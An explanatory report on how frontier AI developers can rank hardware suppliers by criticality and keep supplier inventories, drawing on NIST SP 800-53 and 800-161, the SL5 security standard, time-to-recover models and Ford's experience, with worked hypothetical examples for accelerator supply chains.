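# Supplier criticality inventories and supplier diversity in buying hardware for frontier AI

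## How AI hardware is made and bought, and what can go wrong

A supplier criticality inventory is a record an organization keeps of the companies it buys from. It lists what each supplier provides, which projects depend on it, and how badly those projects would suffer if the supplier failed or someone tampered with its products. The severity of that harm, regardless of its likelihood, is the supplier's criticality. Supplier diversity means having more than one source for the same component or service. Both matter to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, because these companies need enormous quantities of a few products that few firms can make.

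Frontier developers publish little about whom they buy from or how they rank those suppliers. Outsiders rely on written rules, chip companies' disclosures, and inference about how the industry works. Distinguishing these sources matters because a rule that calls for a supplier inventory is not evidence that any developer keeps one.

### From design to data center

An accelerator is a chip built for the calculations used to train and run AI. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips do the same job. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains how these chips are produced. Nvidia's H100, the company's most advanced chip of 2024, is a useful example.

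The work starts with the designer, in this case Nvidia, whose engineers decide what the chip should do, write a detailed model of the circuit's logic, and use specialized software to turn that model into a physical layout. Designers build some blocks themselves and license others from outside vendors. Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer. Some designers share the work with other firms. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, lists Broadcom as Google's long-running partner on the TPU, while Amazon's Annapurna Labs develops Trainium with support from firms such as Marvell and Alchip.

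The layout then goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. For the H100, that is TSMC, of Taiwan. The designer has to choose the foundry well before this point, because the foundry supplies a design kit for one particular manufacturing process and the engineers draw the chip to fit it. A designer therefore cannot move a finished layout to another foundry without redoing at least part of the design work.

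To make the chip, the foundry shines ultraviolet light through stencils, or photomasks, onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The light leaves a pattern in the coating, and etching transfers it to the material underneath. The foundry repeats this cycle for each layer, and the whole process takes hundreds of steps. The finished wafer holds many copies of the circuit, which the foundry cuts into individual chips, or dies. The foundry buys its wafers, chemicals, gases and machines from other suppliers. Its most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, come from the Dutch company ASML.

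A processor die needs fast memory close by. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory that sits beside the processor inside the accelerator package, with vertical connections running through the stack. Specialized memory companies make it, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* lists three major suppliers, including SK Hynix of South Korea.

Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory dies into one accelerator. TSMC also does this for the H100, using a technique called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) that places the GPU alongside six stacks of memory. The finished package is then tested at extreme temperatures and voltages.

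These steps can happen in different countries. TSMC's plant in Phoenix, Arizona, now produces wafers for Blackwell, a newer Nvidia generation, but every die from that plant still crosses the Pacific for packaging, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout chips built in America*. Nvidia said in its annual report for fiscal 2026 that its supply chain was mainly in Asia and that it was expanding into the US and Latin America.

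Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Wistron mount the package on a circuit board, build the board into a server, and assemble the servers into data center racks. Inside the data center, links such as Nvidia's NVLink connect the accelerators within a rack, and a separate high-speed network connects the racks, as Guo and Tomlinson (2026) describe in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*. Accelerators that arrive without the matching network equipment are therefore of little use for training a large model. Developers also need accelerators in large numbers. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, and IAPS cites a later plan with Oracle for a supercomputer with 400,000 of the newer GB200.

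### Supplier tiers

A developer can own such a cluster or rent time on one from a cloud company, and the choice changes how many contracts separate it from each supplier further up the chain. That number is the supplier's tier. A tier-one supplier contracts directly with the buyer, a tier-two supplier contracts with a tier-one supplier, and so on. The number of physical steps the hardware goes through doesn't affect the tier.

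The table shows a plausible series of contracts for one accelerator, first for a developer that buys servers and then for one that rents the same servers.

| Company | Developer buys servers | Developer rents cloud capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | no contract | tier one |
| Server maker | tier one | tier two |
| Accelerator designer | tier two | tier three |
| Foundry | tier three | tier four |
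| Maker of lithography machines | tier four | tier five |

When a developer rents hardware instead of buying it, the foundry moves one tier further away, although the same factory makes the same chip and the developer needs it just as much. Contracts are private, and they vary. A large customer might agree on price and volume directly with Nvidia and pay a server maker only for assembly, which would put Nvidia at tier one and TSMC at tier two. A developer that rents TPUs deals with Google as both cloud company and chip designer, so the foundry is at tier two if Google orders the wafers and at tier three if Broadcom does.

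This bookkeeping matters because buyers know much less about distant suppliers than about near ones. *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022), the main US government guidance on the subject, charts how a buyer's visibility, understanding and control shrink along the chain. One of its examples is a manufacturer that runs short of critical components because ransomware has hit a supplier three tiers down. Yet the minimum under its supplier inventory control is to list tier-one suppliers. A developer that rents all its capacity and records no more than that minimum would list only its cloud company.

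A small survey points the same way. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study by the British innovation company Plexal and GCSCC, an Oxford University cybersecurity center, 78% of workshop participants reported that their organization had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. Only 18 people from 13 organizations completed the survey, and they worked in fields such as transport, finance and defense. Frontier developers buy on a far larger scale and can presumably get more information from their suppliers, but how much more is not public.

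### What can go wrong

Supply can stop without anyone meaning to harm the buyer. An earthquake, a fire or malware can halt a plant and leave orders unfilled. Plexal and GCSCC cite a 2018 case at TSMC, which they describe as a ransomware attack that came in through an outside IT provider. Their source is a 2023 *Forbes* article, so the details are second-hand. A malware attack is deliberate, but for a chip buyer who was not the target, it has the same effect as an accident. All the plant's customers wait, and supply returns when the plant recovers.

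Someone with power over the supply can also block a buyer from getting hardware that is available. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with earlier US export rules for China. In early 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to export the chip there, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). No factory had failed, so the shortage for Chinese buyers would last as long as the policy did.

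American developers face a milder, commercial version of this. A supplier with more orders than it can fill has to choose among its customers. Epoch AI describes all three major HBM makers as effectively sold out, with large customers reportedly offering to pay for new SK Hynix production lines. Whether giving a customer low priority counts as withholding supply is partly a matter of definition. The remedy is closer to that for a refusal than that for a fire, because the buyer has to change the seller's decision or find another seller.

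The third harm is hardware that arrives altered or counterfeit. Deliveries continue, and the buyer may notice nothing. Boyens and colleagues focus mainly on this harm, listing products with malicious functions, counterfeits, and products that are vulnerable because of poor manufacturing. The consequences for an AI developer could be severe. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, point out that an attacker who can modify a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses every other security mechanism. The standard asks developers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, and to examine critical hardware with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. These checks would not restart a stopped factory, and a stock of spare chips does not help if the spares are also altered or counterfeit.

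### Where the rules come from

Most of the written rules grew out of US government computer security, which helps explain why they cover tampering in more detail than shortages. Boyens and colleagues say they leave out many aspects of supply chain risk unrelated to cybersecurity.

Two publications matter here from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurements, tests and technical guidelines. The first is SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). It is a catalogue of controls, which are individual safeguards that an organization can put in place. NIST sorts the controls into 20 families and gives each control a code. SR-6 is the sixth control in the supply chain risk management family, which NIST added in the fifth revision of the catalogue. A number in parentheses,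 as in SR-3(1), marks an enhancement that builds on the basic control. Many controls contain blanks for the organization to fill in, such as which components a control covers or how often a review takes place.

The second publication, SP 800-161 by Boyens and colleagues, explains how to apply such controls to suppliers and adds a few new ones, including the supplier inventory. NIST issued the current revision in 2022 and updated it in November 2024.

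Private companies may use both documents voluntarily, but a contract can make them compulsory. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, a legal commentary, notes that federal contractors have to implement SP 800-53 and that specific government purchases require SP 800-161. A frontier developer that sells to the US government may therefore have to follow them under its contracts.

Neither document deals specifically with AI. The SL5 standard adapts them to frontier developers. It is named after the highest of five security levels that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out in a 2024 report for the research organization RAND on the theft of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Each higher level corresponds to a stronger attacker. Security Level 3 covers organized cybercrime and insiders, and RAND's *Achieving AI Model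 Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls for reaching it within six to 12 months. Security Level 5 describes protection that could plausibly defeat the highest-priority operations of the world's most capable state hackers, which Thiergart and colleagues picture as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

Lisa Thiergart, Philip Reiner and four colleagues wrote the SL5 standard for the SL5 Task Force. This nonprofit effort started in March 2025 within the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that Reiner heads. Thiergart has since become chief executive of Security Level 5, a lab she founded to continue the work. The team is preparing the next version of the standard and building a prototype data center with frontier developers, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page by the research training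 program MATS.

The published text, version 0.1 from March 2026, is voluntary and labelled "Preliminary Draft". It is meant to let developers reach Security Level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and put it into effect within six months of deciding to. This first version therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, including hardware purchases. Chip designers have to build security features into the silicon before manufacturing begins, so asking for them when placing an order is too late.

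In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues thank Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, among others. They note that being listed does not necessarily imply endorsement of everything in the document. The list is good evidence that security staff at both companies helped shape the draft, but not that either company follows it. The Institute for Security and Technology writes that the best current practice at frontier developers falls short of Security Level 5.

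The draft contains less new material on suppliers than its title suggests. For most supply chain controls, it reprints NIST's wording and adds a sentence or two telling developers to apply SP 800-161. The parts written specifically for AI cover which security features to demand in contracts for accelerators and how to check that those features work. NIST has also begun to write about AI data centers, but its own July 2026 draft, by Guo and Tomlinson, covers only the computing environment and leaves the supply chain to a separate initiative.

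## What makes a supplier critical

A developer building a training cluster buys from more companies than it can watch closely, so it needs a way to rank them. Criticality ranks suppliers by how much their failure would harm the buyer's goals, regardless of how likely that failure is. The buyer therefore has to settle its goals before ranking suppliers, since the same supplier can be vital to training next year's model and irrelevant to running this year's.

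### Criticality, risk and spending

Suppose a delivery company has a 50% chance each year of delaying a cluster by one week, and a foundry has a 1% chance of delaying it by 50 weeks. The expected delay from each is half a week a year, so they rank equally by expected loss. The foundry is far more critical, because a developer can absorb a one-week delay with some slack in its schedule, but a delay of nearly a year could make it miss a whole generation of models.

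Risk combines harm and likelihood. In NIST's supply chain guidance, Boyens and colleagues treat criticality as one input to a risk assessment, alongside threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact. They tell organizations to analyze criticality first and revise the result as the other findings come in.

P-SSCRM, a framework for managing software supply chains, instead bases criticality on both the likelihood and the impact of an attack (*G.5.1 Criticality analysis*). The case for leaving likelihood out is mostly practical. In *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain*, Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) point out that managers often cannot estimate the odds of rare, severe events, and that the harm from a stoppage often depends on how long it lasts rather than on what caused it. A buyer can estimate what a halted factory would cost without knowing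 whether an earthquake or a power failure would halt it. The buyer then considers likelihood when choosing which protections to pay for.

The argument is weaker for tampering. A counterfeiter who sells old chips as new and a state that plants a backdoor both deliver altered hardware, but the harm differs enormously. A developer rating the harm from tampering therefore has to imagine a particular attacker.

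Spending is an even worse guide to criticality than expected loss. A developer pays only its tier-one suppliers, so its accounts omit a foundry three contracts away. Investor disclosures have a similar gap. Boyens and colleagues distinguish criticality from materiality, which depends on whether a reasonable investor would think a fact significantly changes the overall picture. A chip company applies the materiality test to its annual report, so the report may omit a cheap part that could halt a customer's data center.

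### How NIST rates programs, systems and components

Engineers were ranking parts by the harm of losing them long before AI clusters existed. In failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), they list the ways each part of a machine can fail, work out how each failure would affect the whole machine, and rank the failures. The classical version considers both how likely a failure is and how severe it would be. *Criticality Analysis Process Model* (Paulsen, Boyens and colleagues, 2018), published as NIST Internal Report 8179, traces formal criticality analysis back to this method and adapts it for information security. *Putting First Things First* (Paulsen, Feldman and Witte, 2018) describes how the project began with a review of dozens of ways to decide what matters most, from medical triage to hazard analysis.

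The report filled a gap in SP 800-53, which told organizations to analyze criticality but gave little detail on how. That instruction is now control RA-9, whose wording appears in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5.1 HIGH*. It requires an organization to identify its critical components and functions by analyzing systems it names, at points in their life cycle that it chooses. Both choices matter for AI hardware. A developer that analyzes a cluster after ordering it has lost most of its chance to act on the result. Not every component needs significant protection, according to a NIST note reproduced in graphgrc's *NIST 800-53v5*, and the analysis is meant to find the few that do.

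Paulsen and colleagues divide the work into five processes, lettered A to E. The example here is a hypothetical developer planning a new training cluster.

In Process A, the developer sets the procedure for the analysis by writing down what it covers, what it assumes, who does which part, and which events will reopen it. Paulsen and colleagues give the discovery of a new vulnerability as one such event. For this developer, a move to a new generation of accelerators would be another.

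Process B rates programs, meaning goals together with the activities that serve them. The developer might have one program to train its next model by a certain date, another to serve its current models to customers, and a third to keep its model weights secret. For the training program, it maps the path from installing hardware to testing it, running the training and evaluating the model. It then considers each activity in five operating states:

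- the activity does not happen at all;
- it happens slowly or unsafely;
- it runs normally;
- it runs faster or produces more than usual;
- it does its job and also something nobody wanted.

Paulsen and colleagues call the last state "unintended operations", which includes tampering. For example, a cluster that has been tampered with could train the model on schedule while leaking its weights. The developer also has to consider how long each state lasts, because a one-day stop does much less harm than a three-month stop, which could make it miss the deadline. The developer then gives each path a baseline rating, such as high, moderate or low.

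Process C repeats the analysis for the systems on the most important paths. In this case, they would be the accelerators, the network that links them, storage, cooling and power. For the training program, the network rates high and a storage system that holds logs from old experiments rates low.

Process D analyzes individual components, such as the memory in an accelerator package, the connectors that carry coolant, or the management controller, a separate small computer on a server's board that lets staff control it remotely. The developer buys most of these ready-made and may learn little about them. Paulsen and colleagues suggest testing a component, getting assurances in the contract, or assuming the component is critical and protecting it accordingly. They also warn that the breakdown could continue to raw materials, so the organization has to decide where to stop. This decision is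 important for AI hardware because an analysis that stops at the finished accelerator would not reach the foundry.

In Process E, reviewers check the ratings from the bottom up, tracing how each component's failure would affect systems and then programs. They look for components that several systems share and for groups of components from one supplier. Suppose the same management controller is in both the training servers and the servers that answer customers. Two teams working separately might each rate it moderate, and only the joint review would show that one flaw could affect both sets of servers. In a hypothetical example by Paulsen and colleagues, an organization replacing its inventory software finds at this stage that some low-rated components supply data to a larger system, where errors in that data would do serious damage. It raises their ratings and later uses the final list to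 decide which parts to stockpile and where to diversify suppliers.

Some of the rules for final ratings need care when applied to AI hardware. A component generally cannot rate higher than the most important system it supports, which is sensible. Paulsen and colleagues also want few components to receive a high rating. They say that if many do, the organization can assume that many of them are outside its control or do not deserve the top rating. A developer that took this advice too literally would downgrade a foundry because it is outside the developer's control, even though the foundry can stop the developer's plans for a year.

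Reviewers also bring likelihood back into the rating during Process E. They may raise or lower a rating after considering existing safeguards, the chance of each bad state and any information about threats, so the final number partly measures criticality and partly measures risk. Paulsen and colleagues suggest a two-digit score to keep the two apart, in which the first digit, from 1 to 5, is the baseline and the second, from 0 to 9, reflects the review. A component scoring 52 would do great harm if it failed, but the review added little to its priority.

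### Dependence on the supplier

The NIST process rates systems and components, but a developer also needs to rate companies. Boyens and colleagues extend the analysis to suppliers at three levels: how much the whole relationship matters to the organization's strategy, how much each supplier matters to a particular activity, and how much each product matters to a particular system. A supplier should presumably rate at least as high as its most critical product. It can deserve a higher rating because bankruptcy would interrupt the supply of all its products at once.

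A supplier can also be less critical than its product if the buyer can easily get the same thing elsewhere. NIST's glossary entry for *criticality* includes one definition based on the consequences of a system's incorrect behavior and another based on how much an organization depends on the system for a mission to succeed. Applied to suppliers, these definitions raise separate questions. A server will not start without a power cable or memory, so both components matter. Many firms make power cables, so a buyer that loses one supplier can order from another. But high-bandwidth memory is sold out, so a buyer that loses one maker may find that the others have none to spare.

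Boyens and colleagues base a supplier's criticality on its role in reaching an objective, and they suggest finding the minimum set of outside products and services that operations require. They also list reliance on a particular supplier's input as a vulnerability, so a developer that assesses both criticality and vulnerability should check that it hasn't counted the same dependence twice.

Having other sources helps much less after tampering than after a loss of supply. If one of five cable makers sold cables with hidden electronics inside, the other four could supply replacements, but they could not undo what the bad cables had already done. When supply is lost, how critical the supplier was depends on how long the developer would need to replace what it had lost and how long it could manage in the meantime.

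### Time to recover and time to survive

David Simchi-Levi, who studies operations at MIT, and his co-authors call these two quantities time to recover and time to survive. Time to recover is how long a supply site takes to return to full function after a stop. If another plant can make up the lost volume within a few weeks by adding a second shift, those weeks are the time to recover, as the trade publication SCDigest explains. Time to survive is the longest the buyer can keep going without any loss of performance while the site is down.

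Their model represents a company's supply chain as a network of sites and parts. It stops one site for its time to recover, then calculates how the company could best respond by moving stock, using other sources or idling plants. Whatever loss remains is that site's impact. In the simplest version, which has a single layer of plants, the calculation is

minimize Σⱼ fⱼlⱼ, subject to Σᵢyᵢⱼ + lⱼ ≥ dⱼt − sⱼ for each product j, and Σⱼyᵢⱼ ≤ cᵢt for each working plant i.

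Here t is the time to recover, lⱼ is the units of product j that the company loses, and fⱼ is the profit on each. For the same product, dⱼ is weekly demand, sⱼ is stock, and yᵢⱼ is what plant i makes during the stop. Plant i's weekly capacity is cᵢ. The first constraint requires production and losses together to cover any demand that stock does not. The second keeps each plant within its capacity.

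If there is one product and no other plant can make it, y is zero and the loss is dt − s, or zero if the stock covers everything. Dividing the loss by weekly demand gives the exposure in weeks, t − s/d. This is the recovery time minus the time to survive, which is the number of weeks the stock lasts. *Identifying Risk Exposure in a Global Retail Supply Chain*, an MIT study of a retailer, also combines the two times in a measure called risk exposure time.

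The table applies this to three suppliers of an invented developer. The goal is to keep installing new accelerators on schedule.

| Supplier | Time to recover | Stock | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | 52 weeks | 6 weeks | 46 weeks |
| Maker of cooling connectors | 20 weeks | 4 weeks | 16 weeks |
| Server assembler | 8 weeks | 6 weeks | 2 weeks |

The foundry has by far the largest gap, but losing the connector maker would stop the work soonest. The stock of connectors runs out after four weeks, two weeks before the others. A developer might start with the connectors when deciding what to fix this month, but would worry more about the foundry when planning several years ahead.

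All the numbers are less certain than they look. Suppliers tend to be optimistic about how fast they can recover, according to Simchi-Levi and colleagues. If each of the three took 50% longer to recover than promised, the assembler's gap would grow from 2 weeks to 6 and the foundry's from 46 to 72. The weeks of stock also depend on the developer's plans. If it doubled the pace of installation, six weeks of stock would last three. Goods already on their way count as stock too, so after a foundry stops, the dies it has already sent for packaging continue to become accelerators for a while.

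The calculation also assumes that a supplier either works normally or stops completely. If the foundry ran at half its normal output for the whole 52 weeks, the six weeks of stock would last 12. The developer would then install at half speed for 40 weeks and end up 20 weeks behind instead of 46. Partial failures like this are probably common, and a developer could estimate the delay from several of them as well as from a complete stoppage.

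Simchi-Levi and colleagues suggest comparing the two times before spending effort on precise figures. If a buyer could survive without a supplier for far longer than the supplier is estimated to need to recover, an error in the estimate matters little. Close questioning is best kept for suppliers the buyer could survive without only briefly.

### What Ford learned about spending

The team applied the model at Ford over three years. Ford made about six million vehicles a year, bought from some 1,400 direct suppliers, and had up to ten tiers between itself and its raw materials. Its managers estimated that a traditional risk analysis of all its direct suppliers' sites would take two or three years and be out of date by the end.

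One run of the model covered 4,534 sites that supported Ford's North American assembly plants. Stopping any one of 2,773 of them (about 61%) would not have reduced Ford's vehicle production, given the stock and alternatives it had at the time. Another 408 sites (9%) were in the highest impact category. Elsewhere in the paper, the number of direct supplier sites with some impact is 2,600, which does not match these counts, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

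Among the sites with very high impact, the profit Ford would lose was not correlated with its spending there. Some expensive parts, such as seats and instrument panels, were important. Ford's buyers had paid little attention to a cheap sensor that also proved important because it affected many vehicles. Ford was monitoring more than 400 other sites whose loss would hardly have mattered. A two-week stop at a site that the model newly ranked as high-impact would have cost between several hundred thousand dollars and $2.5 billion in revenue.

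Many of Ford's suppliers had a time to survive of less than a week. Carmakers often keep stock low on purpose. Michel Baudin's blog (2020) describes Toyota's approach, in which a plant holds enough stock to cover minor stoppages, icy roads and traffic jams, but not fires or floods. Some of Ford's supplier sites, however, had a time to survive of many months, in a few cases almost a year. SCDigest describes this as a chance for Ford to cut stock and share the savings.

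The Ford data come from one company at one time, and the published version is masked. Ford also makes cars, which need thousands of different parts from established suppliers. A frontier developer probably spends most of its hardware money on accelerators, which are obviously critical, so spending may match criticality more closely among its largest suppliers. Ford's experience is more useful as a warning that a developer can overlook critical suppliers it spends little on.

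### Cheap parts, firmware and installed hardware

The cooling connector is this kind of part. It costs almost nothing compared with an accelerator, but a liquid-cooled rack cannot run without it. Under NIST's rules, the connector can rate as high as the cluster it serves. Its 16-week gap puts it well ahead of the server assembler, even though the developer may pay the assembler far more. Its low price also makes the problem harder to fix. Simchi-Levi and colleagues found low-spend, high-impact suppliers the most difficult group to manage, because a small customer cannot easily make a supplier open a second site. The rating would drop quickly if the developer used a standard connector that several companies make.

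A firmware vendor is almost the reverse case. Firmware is the software built into a device to control its hardware. Suppose a small company writes it for the management controllers in every server the developer owns. If the company closed tomorrow, the servers would keep running on their existing firmware, though the lack of new security fixes would matter more over time. But an attacker who broke into the company and put malicious code in an update could gain remote control of every server.

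A single score is misleading here, because averaging a very low rating for lost supply with a very high one for tampering gives a moderate score that reflects neither danger. Paulsen and colleagues mention ranking components by the number of scenarios that affect them, but that would also underrate the vendor, which is dangerous mainly in the state of unintended operations. Separate ratings for lost supply and for compromise avoid the problem.

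Ford and a frontier developer differ most in what happens to a part after delivery. A car plant uses up seats with every car it builds, so production stops soon after seat deliveries do. An accelerator works in the data center for years. If all accelerator deliveries stopped today, models already in use could keep running, and a training run on an installed cluster could finish. The developer could no longer expand its computing capacity, and later could not replace hardware that breaks.

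How long a developer can maintain current service without new hardware depends on how fast demand is growing. If a developer owns 100,000 accelerators, needs 80,000 of them to serve its customers, and loses 5,000 a year to breakdowns, it could go four years without a delivery under steady demand. If demand doubled every year and the developer found no way to serve customers more efficiently, it would run short after about 16 weeks. The gaps in the table apply only to the goal of adding hardware on schedule, where a stop in supply begins to hurt as soon as stock runs out. A developer that rated its suppliers only by how a stop would affect current service would greatly underrate how critical the foundry is.

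Durable hardware doesn't protect a buyer against tampering, because an altered chip stays in place as long as a good one. It also doesn't protect against losing a supplier whose product or service is needed continuously. Accelerators stop at once if the electricity fails and the site has no backup power. A developer that rents its capacity also depends on its cloud company every day, and if that company cut it off, the developer would lose access to chips that still worked.

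## Building the supplier inventory

A criticality rating is useful only if the people who sign contracts and plan clusters can find it. Boyens and colleagues tell organizations to record it in a supplier inventory under SR-13, a control they created for SP 800-161. The supply chain controls in SP 800-53, the larger catalogue, stop at SR-12, as do those in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's catalogue. The baseline in SP 800-161, its recommended starting set of supply chain controls, also omits SR-13. A company can therefore follow SP 800-53 in full, or the whole SP 800-161 baseline, without keeping a separate list of its suppliers.

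### What SR-13 requires

The inventory has to cover at least the tier-one suppliers that "may present a cybersecurity risk". Each record needs the contract or order identifier, a description of what the supplier provides, the program, project or system that uses it, and a criticality level that matches the importance of that program or system. The required facts don't include the supplier's name, presumably because NIST took it for granted.

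The two records below belong to a fictional developer that trains its models on a rented cluster and serves customers from its own data center.

| Required fact | Cloud company | Accelerator vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Contract identifier | Contract C-118, order 4 | Contract H-032, delivery order 2 |
| Product or service | 60,000 rented accelerators with storage and networking | 20,000 accelerators, network switches and firmware updates |
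| System that uses it | Training cluster for the next model | Data center that serves customers |
| Criticality level | High | High |

The contract identifier lets the reader look up the delivery dates, the notice period and the terms for ending the deal. Listing suppliers by contract also means that one company can appear several times. If the same cloud company stores logs from old experiments under order 2, that line would rate low, and someone who looked only at it could conclude that the company hardly matters. The developer therefore also needs a rating for the whole company.

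Staff can use the system field to find which systems contain a given product. If the vendor announces a flaw in its switch firmware, the developer can see at once that it affects the data center that serves customers but not the training cluster.

Both suppliers rate high, the cloud company mainly because losing it would stop training at once, and the vendor mainly because its firmware updates could be tampered with. One column can't show this difference, but SR-13 leaves the level of detail to the organization, so the developer can rate lost supply and tampering separately. The developer could also add the supplier's time to recover, the weeks of stock on hand, and the location of the factories, though none of these is required.

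Two phrases in the control could mislead a buyer who reads them too literally. The criticality level has to match the system that uses the product, so every supplier to the training cluster would start at high, including the maker of its power cables. In the guidance that accompanies the control, Boyens and colleagues correct for this by adding the buyer's dependence on a supplier as a reason to rank it above others. The control also covers only suppliers that may present a cybersecurity risk. A cooling connector contains no software, so a security team might leave its maker off the list, although a shortage of connectors could hold up a cluster for months.

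NIST also leaves the review interval for each organization to set. Thiergart and colleagues fill in many such blanks for frontier developers, including an annual review of the access agreements that staff sign, but they set no interval for the supplier inventory. A yearly review alone would be too slow for a company that keeps adding clusters. If the company reviewed its inventory every January and rented a new cluster each quarter, the inventory would lack all four by December. Adding a record whenever someone signs a contract avoids this and takes little work. The company can then use the periodic review to find changes that no new contract would reveal, such as the sale of a supplier to another company.

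### How the SL5 standard differs

The SL5 standard reprints the text of SR-13 and adds one sentence of guidance. Under that guidance, developers apply SP 800-161 by keeping a comprehensive, criticality-based inventory of "all suppliers", with their identities, products and "assigned risk levels". NIST's minimum is tier-one suppliers and criticality levels, so the guidance changes both which suppliers developers list and what kind of level they record.

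"All suppliers" could mean all direct suppliers, whether or not they pose a cybersecurity risk. That reading usefully adds the connector maker, but it also adds irrelevant suppliers such as the office caterer. The phrase could also mean every company at every tier, but no developer could finish that list. Ford, for example, would have had to trace its parts back to the mines. Under a workable reading between these two, a developer would record every direct supplier of hardware and computing capacity, then follow the chain further for those that rate high. The draft's separate guidance on subcontractors supports this reading by calling for research into suppliers further up the chain.

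Ranking suppliers by risk instead of criticality would change the order, because a supplier that often causes short delays can get the same risk level as one that could, very rarely, cause a long delay. Risk levels also change with events. If a trade dispute eases, a supplier's risk falls, but the developer needs its products as much as before. A security team deciding whom to investigate this month would want the risk level, while someone deciding where to hold spare stock also needs to know the criticality.

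Thiergart and colleagues may not have meant anything so precise, since they call the inventory "criticality-based" in the same sentence. The reprinted NIST text still requires a criticality level, so a developer that followed the whole entry would record both criticality and risk levels. A developer that followed only the added sentence might record risk levels alone and leave out the system that uses each product. It would then have no easy way to update its ratings when its plans changed.

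### What a tier-one list leaves out

Suppose a developer rents all its capacity from three cloud companies, and its inventory lists each with a high criticality rating. If all three fill their data centers with accelerators from the same foundry, a stop at that foundry would halt expansion at all of them. The inventory would not show this shared dependency, so the developer's purchases would look more diversified than they are.

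Leaving a supplier off the inventory matters even if everyone at a frontier developer knows of it, as with TSMC. Staff use the list to decide which suppliers to review, question and budget for the failure of. The omission is more serious for obscure companies, such as the maker of a management controller, that staff may never have heard of.

An incomplete inventory also weakens checks for tampering. NIST SP 800-53 gives a change in factory location or in a part's supplier as a reason to inspect hardware. A developer that has recorded only three cloud companies can't notice either change.

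SR-13 requires the inventory to cover at least tier-one suppliers, so it can include others. The organization sets its own parameters for what counts as tier one, and the inventory must be detailed enough to assess criticality. A developer that depends on a foundry could reasonably conclude that a list without the foundry isn't detailed enough. It would then have to identify its suppliers beyond tier one.

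### Passing requirements down the chain

One way is to make each supplier responsible for the next. Under SR-3(3), an enhancement called sub-tier flow down, an organization ensures that the controls in its contracts with direct suppliers also appear in those suppliers' contracts with their subcontractors. In the cloud example, the developer would sign only the first of four contracts. It would write a requirement into its contract with the cloud company, which would put the same requirement in its contract with the server maker, and so on to the foundry.

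The developer has to choose which controls to pass on to its suppliers. Boyens and colleagues mark the controls that should flow down to subcontractors, including criticality analysis but not the supplier inventory (SR-13). A developer that copied their selection would require its suppliers to work out which components matter most, but not to keep a list of who makes them, unless it added SR-13 itself.

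A less demanding option is to examine how well a supplier assesses its own second-tier and third-tier suppliers, as NIST suggests in SR-6, its control for supplier reviews. A cloud company might accept this more readily, since it can describe its methods without naming those suppliers. But the developer still wouldn't learn whether two of its clouds depend on the same factory.

Flow-down is hard to enforce. The developer has no contract with the server maker or the chip designer, so if the server maker leaves the requirement out of its contract with the designer, the developer can complain only to the cloud company. A designer with more orders than it can fill also has little reason to accept extra terms for a customer three contracts away.

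Even when every company signs, the promises may rest on little investigation. Congress has barred US agencies from buying certain electronics that contain chips from Chinese companies of concern, such as the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, from December 23, 2027. In February 2026 the FAR Council, which writes federal purchasing rules, published *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), a proposed rule to carry out part of the ban. Contractors would make a "reasonable inquiry" into their supply chains, certify in their offers that the products contain no banned chips, and notify the government within 72 hours if they later found any, according to DLA Piper's *FAR proposed rule would prohibit certain semiconductor products and services* (2026).

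An earlier notice about the same ban defined a reasonable inquiry as one that uncovers information the contractor already has. The legal alert *FAR Council Kicks Off Rulemaking to Ban Certain Semiconductor Purchases* adds that contractors could rely on certificates from their subcontractors and would not need independent audits. Under those terms, a certificate could pass from company to company without anyone checking the factory. This system costs little and gives the government someone to hold responsible, but it is less useful for a developer's inventory because a certificate that a server contains no banned chips does not identify the company that made the server's chips.

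### Researching distant suppliers

A developer can also investigate suppliers itself. Boyens and colleagues recommend researching potential suppliers and the companies they depend on, such as fourth- and fifth-party suppliers, before awarding a contract. They say this research can help avoid single points of failure. If the findings are poor, the buyer can still refuse to sign.

In the usual numbering, a tier-one (direct) supplier is a third party, a tier-two supplier is a fourth party, and a tier-three supplier is a fifth party. For a developer that rents from a cloud company, the fourth party is typically the server maker, the fifth the accelerator designer, and the sixth the foundry. Thiergart and colleagues repeat the phrase "fourth- and fifth-party suppliers" in the SL5 standard, but a developer whose inventory ended there would leave out the foundry.

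Outsiders can learn a good deal about well-known accelerators without the companies' help. Epoch AI estimates how many chips of each type designers produce each quarter, then uses each chip's specifications and assumed manufacturing yields to estimate the wafers, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory needed to make them. It compares the results with its estimates of total supply.

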